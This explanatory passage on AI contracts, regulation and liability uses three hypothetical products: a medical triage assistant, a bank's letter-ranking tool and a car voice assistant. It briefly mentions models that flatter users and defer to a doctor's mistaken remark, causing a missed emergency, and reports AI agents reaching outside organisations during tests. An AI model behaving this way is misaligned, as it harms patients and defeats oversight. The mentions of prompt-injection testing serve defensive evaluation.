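Security flaws can shift this balance suddenly, since attackers may start using a weakness as soon as someone publishes it. The maker can reduce the risk of waiting by preparing a fast test. With 1,000 recordings ready and a program to score the ratings, it could check an urgent fix in a day and catch the worst faults, then finish the slower clinical review while the new version is in use. I would pin any model that makes decisions as serious as Product A's, but only if the maker has such a test ready and a deadline for reviewing the choice. A company that pins a version and stops looking at new ones will eventually see its version retired and have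 no tested replacement.

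## What contracts between developers and product makers settle

A contract can entitle the product maker to information and notice of changes, and decide which company pays when something goes wrong. It generally can't remove a duty that a regulator places on the product maker. If the developer of Product B's model agreed to pay for every wrongly ranked letter, the regulator would still hold the bank responsible for the ranking, and the bank would have to collect the money from the developer. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. Product A's maker rents its model through a cloud host, so a promise from the host gives it little protection if the developer has made no similar promise to the host.

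### The standard terms

Small customers usually accept a developer's standard terms online. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that OpenAI's current services agreement has applied since 1 January 2026. The OpenAI column below follows the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas found that the current version has the same liability cap and right to leave after a reduction in service.

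| Subject | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | "As is", but the service must match its documentation |
| Liability cap | Fees from the previous 12 months | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outside claims the customer covers | Those about its data or forbidden uses | Also those about its own application |
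| Changes to the model | No promise of notice | An email if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Ending the agreement early | Either side may leave for any reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Mainly for a serious breach or insolvency |
| Audit | None | A yearly copy of security audit reports |
| Developer's logs | No right to see them | No right to see them |
| Help after a harmful output | None promised | None promised |

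Both agreements have detailed rules on who owns the outputs and what the developer may do with customers' data, but very little on how the model behaves. Product B's bank could use the security reports that OpenAI shares to check whether its customers' letters are protected from theft, but not whether the model reads them fairly.

The liability cap can be very low because renting a model is cheap. Suppose the bank sends the model 2,000 hardship requests a month at 3 cents each and buys nothing else from the developer. It pays $720 a year, which is also the most it could normally recover. If an update makes the model rank an extra 20 urgent requests too low each month, 60 customers will be affected in three months. Compensating them at $500 each would cost the bank $30,000, about 42 times the cap. The developer could also argue that this compensation is an indirect loss, which both agreements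 exclude.

The customer can owe much more. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, a customer must cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over the customer's application, and the cap does not apply. If a patient sued OpenAI over a rating from Product A, the device maker could owe OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. OpenAI would usually owe the device maker no more than a year's fees if the maker lost money because the model gave a bad rating.

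After OpenAI gives notice of reduced functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave and must then give 30 days' notice. Product B's bank could barely run its weekly test in those five days, and a device maker that needs six weeks of clinical review could not finish in time. An update that changes the rankings may not count as a reduction in functionality.

TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre published a comparison of AI vendors' terms in March 2025. It found that 88% of the vendors capped their own liability, 33% covered intellectual property claims and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. The comparison covers AI vendors in general, so it is only a rough guide to what foundation model developers offer, but it suggests that OpenAI's documentation promise is unusual. That promise could be valuable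 to a product maker if the documentation included error rates, but a promise to match a list of features and input limits would not help much with a wrong urgency rating.

### Rules on testing and training

Some standard terms could interfere with checks that regulators expect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and getting round safeguards, but allow model evaluation and benchmarking. The FDA's proposed benchmarks include hidden instructions, so Product A's maker would need to check whether someone in the consulting room could trick the assistant. It is unclear whether the policies allow such a test, so the maker should get written permission before running it.

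Product C's maker might use a large model's answers to train a small voice assistant that runs inside the car. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's models or services, unless their agreement allows it. Anthropic forbids training competing models. A carmaker that plans to replace a developer's assistant with its own small model would be wise to settle whether it may train on the developer's outputs before it collects them.

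### Restrictions on medical and financial use

Developers set different limits on high-risk uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not exclude any industry outright. According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires qualified human review, disclosure that AI is involved and independent safety controls for recommendations in areas such as medicine and credit. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine, credit and safety components. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* banned clinical use, medical advice and any use that needs a device regulator's clearance. Under those terms, which Google may have changed since, Product A's maker could not rent the model.

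An organisation that uses a product can cause the product's maker to breach a condition on human review. Product A complies with OpenAI's rule as long as a nurse checks each rating. If a hospital lets the assistant reorder the waiting list by itself, the device maker could be in breach. The problem is less obvious with Product B. Staff may review every letter they open, but if they never reach the customers at the bottom of the list, the software has in effect turned those customers away by itself.

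OpenAI's medical terms are the hardest to interpret. *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, states that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions. In the section on ChatGPT for Healthcare, the company tells users to verify the output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. OpenAI also has ChatGPT for Clinicians. In finance, the company limits ChatGPT for Financial Services to "informational purposes" but uses the phrase "Built for the standards of finance" in its marketing to banks.

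These statements do not directly contradict each other. A hospital can use a chat model to draft letters without diagnosing anyone, and the slogan for banks introduces a promise about security, reliability and control, not about the quality of financial advice. But it is hard to see how a clinician could use a model's output to make a decision about a patient without using it for diagnosis or treatment.

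The sentence about diagnosis is also not quite a ban, because OpenAI adds that customers who use its services in health care must comply with the law. Product A's maker might read this as permission to proceed at its own risk. After an accident, OpenAI could cite the same sentence as evidence that it never offered the model for diagnosis.

### When an exclusion should count

Suppose a model developer's sales team shows the maker of Product A how well the model sorts patients. The maker then signs the developer's standard terms, which exclude high-risk medical use. A year later the assistant misses several emergencies. The maker asks for the developer's records of similar faults, and the developer replies that it never agreed to this use.

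Under the AI Act, the company that first supplied a finished AI system can avoid the duty to help a new provider by clearly stating that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of models and other components, has no such exception. Schnurr proposes letting these suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would not count if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had shown through its conduct, such as marketing the model for high-risk uses, that it knew of the use and accepted it. In the example, the developer would have to help. Schnurr also argues that the two companies can't waive the duty once it applies, although they can agree on how to carry it out.

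The proposal would stop developers from inviting medical customers in and then disowning them, but there are several objections to it:

- **The wording of the Act.** Lawmakers wrote an exception for finished systems and left it out of the paragraph on components. A court could conclude that they did so deliberately.
- **Proof.** The device maker would have to show what a large company knew. A developer might also tell its sales staff not to ask customers about their plans.
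- **Cloud hosts.** Schnurr's rule depends on a direct contract. If Product A's maker rents the model through a host, the developer's own marketing would not create a duty, however plainly it was aimed at hospitals.
- **Ambiguous marketing.** An advertisement showing nurses might be about shift planning. If any health care offering could count as acceptance, developers might withdraw useful ones, such as special privacy terms for patient records.

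The problem of proof is the easiest to solve. The device maker can describe Product A's purpose in the order form and ask the developer to sign it. If the developer refuses, the maker at least learns this before building anything. Developers can also find out more about a product than they might admit. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its services.

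An exclusion would matter to the maker even if the law ignored it, because a developer that finds a forbidden use can suspend the customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. A hospital could lose an approved device overnight because its maker had broken the model's terms of use.

### Terms that regulators require or recommend

Article 30 of DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology risks, lists clauses that a bank's contract with a technology supplier must contain. The supplier must describe the service, cooperate with the bank's regulators and help with technology incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also include measurable performance targets, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition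 period when the contract ends.

Product B might qualify for the longer list. DORA treats a function as critical or important if its defective performance, even without an outage, would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law, and mishandling customers in hardship could do that. The clause on incidents would probably not cover a model that ranks letters badly on a secure server, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of computer systems.

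Large suppliers offer ready-made contract additions for this purpose. Microsoft (2024), which hosts other companies' models and sells its own services, has a DORA addendum that applies only if the law covers the customer, and only as far as the law requires, so it does not cover a British or American bank. Smaller suppliers have followed. Cogny, which sells AI-powered marketing software, has a *DORA Addendum* (2026) that took effect in April 2026. Cogny does not offer its self-service plan to financial firms for regulated functions, so a bank that needs these clauses has to use the other plan.

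Mandatory clauses help a small bank negotiate because they limit what it can agree to. A developer can refuse to change its standard terms for an ordinary customer, but a bank covered by DORA can reply that it can't lawfully sign terms that omit the clauses, and that every other EU bank will have the same problem.

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for the written agreements that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the Office must consider the needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge in an easy-to-use electronic format. In June 2026, Schnurr was still suggesting what the terms might contain, so they had probably not been published. Good model terms would save a small device maker the cost of drafting its own, but a developer could still refuse them.

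The medical device industry already uses quality agreements, in which a maker and its supplier divide up practical tasks. A battery supplier might agree to keep production records, announce changes to materials and help investigate complaints. In the EU, the independent bodies that assess devices can also visit important suppliers without warning, so device makers often write a right of entry into these agreements. A standard agreement for renting a model includes none of these terms, so Product A's maker would have to negotiate a separate agreement with the host, the developer or both.

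### Will bargaining produce enough disclosure?

If product makers need information, developers that provide it should win more customers. Schnurr sees such an incentive for suppliers of high-risk systems, though he warns that unequal power and knowledge may prevent good agreements. Bargaining would be enough on its own only if the product maker knew what to ask, could switch to another developer, could check the answers and bore the consequences of failure.

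A bank knows to ask about outages and data theft, but it is much less likely to ask whether the model favours well-written letters, because it would need to suspect that fault first. A broad clause can help by requiring the developer to disclose any known fault that affects how the model compares or judges people's writing, which leaves the developer to work out what is relevant. But a developer that has never looked for such faults could truthfully say it knows of none.

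The bank has many models to choose from and could move Product B to another one after repeating its tests. But switching between Anthropic and OpenAI would not solve the problem, because both cap their liability at a year's fees and promise no help after a harmful output. Developers compete on price and ability, which buyers can compare easily. A carmaker choosing a driving model is in a better position, because its supplier may have only a few customers and need to keep each of them.

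The contract that OpenAI uses for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, gives some idea of what a powerful customer can get. Unlike customers under the standard text of May 2025, the government does not have to cover claims against OpenAI. OpenAI also can't suspend the service just because a customer has broken its policies, and it must keep working during a dispute and refund unused fees if it discontinues a service. Some of these differences may come from a general update to OpenAI's terms between the two dates, and others reflect federal contract law more than hard bargaining. Even so, the contract does not require OpenAI to disclose training data, test results or known faults, though the government may never have asked for them.

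The bank can check some of the developer's answers more easily than others. If the developer gives an error rate for long letters, the bank can test it. If the developer says that the people who rated the model's answers during training were told to ignore spelling, the bank has to trust the developer or pay for an independent reviewer, and the developer would have to let the reviewer in. With damages capped at a few hundred dollars, the developer would risk little beyond its reputation by answering carelessly.

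The last condition fails most clearly for Product B. Suppose better disclosure would remove a 20% chance of a failure that costs the bank $50,000 and its customers $500,000. The disclosure is then worth $110,000 to the bank and its customers together, but only $10,000 to the bank. If the developer's price and the lawyers' fees come to $40,000, the bank will not pay, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. Fines and compensation can make the bank bear more of its customers' losses, but only if someone discovers that the rankings were wrong.

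Bargaining is also least reliable after an accident, when each company has reason to keep quiet. Schnurr recommends that contracts plan for such breakdowns and that regulators provide a fallback where a contract fails. That seems right. Contracts are a good way to settle what one product needs, such as access to a particular version of the model, but the law would have to guarantee that product makers are told basic facts like known faults, because most of them can't insist on it.

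### A contract for Product B

The table outlines what the bank behind Product B would want. The last column is a judgement based on the standard terms and on how much each clause would burden the developer.

| Clause | What it would provide | Could a small bank get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Written confirmation that the bank may rank hardship requests if staff read every letter | Probably |
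| Testing | Permission to test the product with misleading or hostile letters | Probably |
| Fixed version | The same version for six months after its replacement appears | Only if the developer offers this to everyone |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the model or its filters, except urgent fixes | Unlikely |
| Known faults | Any fault that affects how the model judges writing, including those other customers report | Unlikely, beyond published documents |
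| Logs | The exact version behind each answer, and records kept during a dispute | Partly, if version labels are a standard feature |
| Incidents | A named contact who replies within two working days | Perhaps, as paid support |
| Audit | Access for the bank and its regulator | More likely in the EU, if DORA's longer list applies |
| Liability | A cap high enough to cover compensation after an unannounced change | Very unlikely |

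A large bank could probably get notice of changes and a higher cap, especially if it spends millions on the developer's other services. A small bank might do better by buying through a software company that has already negotiated these terms for many banks, though it would need to check that the terms also bind the developer.

The small bank can make up for some missing clauses itself. It should keep its own copy of every letter, instruction and ranking, because the developer may delete its records. Under its terms, OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending. The bank can also run its weekly test without anyone's help, and have staff clear the whole list each day so that a low-ranked letter waits hours instead of weeks. If staff can't clear the list daily and the developer won't promise notice of changes, opening the letters in order of arrival may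 be safer.

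## Who pays when the product causes harm

Contracts settle how a developer and a product maker share a loss, but an injured patient or cyclist has usually signed neither company's terms. Injured people therefore depend on civil liability, the law on who must compensate whom. Regulatory responsibility is separate and concerns which company must prevent harm and prove that it followed the rules.

Regulatory responsibility and liability for harm can fall on different companies. The developer of Product A's model needs no approval from a device regulator, but a patient may be able to sue the developer. In Britain, the authorised company answers to the government for how a self-driving car drives, but the car's insurer pays the victim first.

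Following the rules does not always protect a company from a claim. Under the EU's new product liability law, compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement caused the defect. In the United States, Supreme Court decisions protect manufacturers from many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. They give manufacturers much less protection for devices that the FDA cleared by comparing them with older ones, as it did with UpDoc.

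### The new Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

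EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the Directive into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. If a country is late, patients there may be unable to claim under the new rules, because an EU directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. Courts there would have to interpret the old national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

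The new rules can also apply to an older product. If Product A went on sale in 2025 and its maker replaced the model in 2027, Product A would probably count as a new product from the day of the replacement, provided the change was a substantial modification.

### Is a rented model a component?

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, and it can be a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. One of the Directive's examples is a voice assistant that controls a product by spoken command, which is similar to the assistant in Product C.

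Product A cannot summarise or rate anything without its rented model, so the model fits the definition well. The developer could still argue that the Directive names providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not mention providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats separately. This argument is weak because the Directive covers software developers in general. The developer could also argue that it supplies only text, since the Directive excludes information. That argument would be stronger for an e-book of medical advice than for a program that produces a new rating for each patient. No court has decided either point.

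The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published an open-weight model this way and Product A's maker built it into the product, the patient could sue the maker but not the university. A company that releases weights to attract paying customers for its hosting service would find it harder to claim this exemption.

### When the model itself is defective

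A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts look at how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and who those people are. They can also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A smoke alarm that stays silent fails in this way, and an urgency rating has much the same purpose as the alarm.

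This test is harder to apply to a general chat model, which has no single purpose. A model's tendency to agree with the user may be a nuisance in an email assistant but dangerous in Product A. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The model's developer would therefore argue that the model was safe enough for ordinary use and that the mistake was using it to sort patients.

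That argument would be weaker if the developer had marketed the model to hospitals. A line in its terms against medical use would help the developer, but under the Directive a company cannot make a defective product safe by adding a warning.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the cause was software or an update within its control, which includes another company's updates if the manufacturer has agreed to them. Product A's maker rents a model that the developer may change, so it has probably agreed to the changes. It could therefore owe compensation for harm caused by an update that nobody told it about.

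### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the device maker may get test results and usage logs but nothing about the model's training. The maker cannot hand over records it never had, and a court should not treat that as a refusal. Patients therefore have good reason to sue the model's developer too, even if the device maker could afford to pay the whole claim.

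A second presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The Directive gives machine learning and medical devices as examples of sources of this difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut the presumption. A third presumption applies when a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, including a logging requirement.

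### A missed emergency in Product A

A woman in an EU country that has adopted the new rules tells her doctor about nausea and tiredness. The doctor says it is probably indigestion, Product A rates the case as routine, and she has a heart attack two days later. In later tests, Product A repeatedly lowers its rating after a remark like the doctor's. When the maker runs the swap test, a different model rates the same recordings as urgent.

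| Who | What they would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, against the device maker | Lasting heart damage, a defect in Product A, and a link between them | Showing that an urgent rating would have led to treatment in time |
| Patient, against the developer | Also that the model was defective and made Product A defective | Deciding what safety to expect of a general model |
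| Device maker, in its defence | A recognised defence, such as that the best available science could not have revealed the defect | Researchers have published a good deal about models that flatter users |
| Device maker, to recover from the developer | That the developer is liable too, and that their contract allows recovery | The cap in the developer's standard terms |
| Developer, in its defence | That the defect came from Product A's design or its maker's instructions | The fault disappeared when the maker changed only the model |

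The device maker might reply that its assistant misses 3% of emergencies while nurses miss 5%. That would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the case, because the patient could answer that the product fails predictably whenever the doctor's first guess is wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most. The maker also could not reduce what it owes her by arguing that a nurse should have checked the rating. It would have to seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards.

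Causation may be the closest question. Suppose 60% of such patients suffer lasting damage when treatment comes two days late, and 30% do when it is immediate. If prompt treatment never makes anyone worse, the delay caused half of the cases of lasting damage among patients treated late. A court asking whether the delay more likely than not caused this patient's damage would find the evidence evenly balanced. The presumption for complex cases could help her, though the defendants would argue that doctors routinely calculate such odds without excessive difficulty.

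If the device maker and the model developer are both liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either. If the maker pays her €400,000 and the developer's contract caps what the maker can recover at a year's fees, say €52,000, the maker will be €348,000 short. No contract can limit what the patient receives, but the Directive mostly leaves claims between companies to national law. It expressly allows a maker to waive its claim against a small software supplier. It has no such provision for large ones, so the maker could argue that a big developer's cap should not apply.

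### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive would seldom help Product B's customers, because it does not compensate purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own. A customer whose arrears grew while her letter waited could instead sue the bank for breach of contract or negligence, but she would then need to find out how the ranking worked.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament have renewed calls for liability rules after AI agents reached outside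 organisations during tests. Even the withdrawn proposal might not have helped Product B's customers get evidence, because the ranking may not be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Component suppliers in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow a rule for component suppliers from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under that rule, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells a valve with no defect is not liable just because a customer puts it in a badly designed boiler.

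A developer that rents out a chat model on standard terms has done little to integrate it into Product A. If its engineers spent a month helping the device maker write instructions, the developer would be more exposed to liability. This gives developers a reason to avoid medical customers, even those that need help making their products safe.

The patient could also claim negligence, which requires proving that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. A record showing that the developer knew its model deferred to doctors and told nobody would be strong evidence. In the United States, she can demand documents from companies she hasn't sued, so she may get such a record more easily than a European patient would.

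Few rulings address companies far up the value chain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer proceed. The May 2025 ruling also kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component. But the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and they described unusually close ties between Google and the developer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable for its part in the product.

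In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court allowed job applicants to bring discrimination claims directly against Workday, whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. By the same reasoning, a software company that ranked a bank's customers might face direct claims under some laws. A developer that only supplied the software's underlying model would be further removed, because the bank delegated no decision to it.

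### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would make developers easier to sue, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) instead emphasises civil penalties, which punish a company but do not normally compensate its victims.

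The liability rule would apply to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. It less clearly applies to a low urgency rating, which may not count as an action "against" a patient. Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closer to ordinary product liability. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design and failure to warn among the possible claims against developers. Companies that deploy a system could ask the court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. For Product A, that could leave the device maker in the case without the hospital. The text from the Senate Judiciary Committee covers AI built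 into other software, so the model's developer might also be liable.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a template bill for US states that treats the developer of a frontier model as a manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model. A device maker that fine-tuned a model on its own records might therefore relieve the developer of liability for faults the model already had. The bill could also make companies along the value chain jointly liable.

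### Britain's insurer-first rule

Britain gives people harmed by self-driving vehicles a faster route to compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A cyclist knocked down by Product C would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that the driving model was defective.

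The insurer would then pursue the carmaker, and the carmaker might pursue the AI model's supplier. An insurer can do this more easily than a cyclist because it handles many claims and can compare accidents in cars that use the same AI model. It may still decide that a claim for £20,000 isn't worth £50,000 of expert evidence. In that case drivers pay through their premiums, and the supplier has less reason to fix the model.

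An insurer can exclude or reduce cover for the policyholder's own injuries if the policyholder made forbidden software changes or failed to install updates that they knew, or should have known, were critical to safety. The scheme does not cover driver assistance, where the driver's ordinary motor insurance applies.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Product makers have less certainty about their own insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. One excludes bodily injury. If Product A's maker renewed a policy with that clause, it could lose cover for a missed heart attack. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for other kinds of policy, including those for professional errors.

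Insurers have reason to worry about many products sharing one model. An insurer that covers 200 device makers, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim, expects to pay €2 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is below 1 in 100,000. If all 200 products fail together because they share a model, the expected cost is the same, but there is a 1% chance each year of a €200 million bill.

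Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Coverage can depend on how far performance has fallen since an initial assessment. Such a policy would suit a bank whose rankings got worse after an update, but not one whose model already had the fault when the insurer assessed it.
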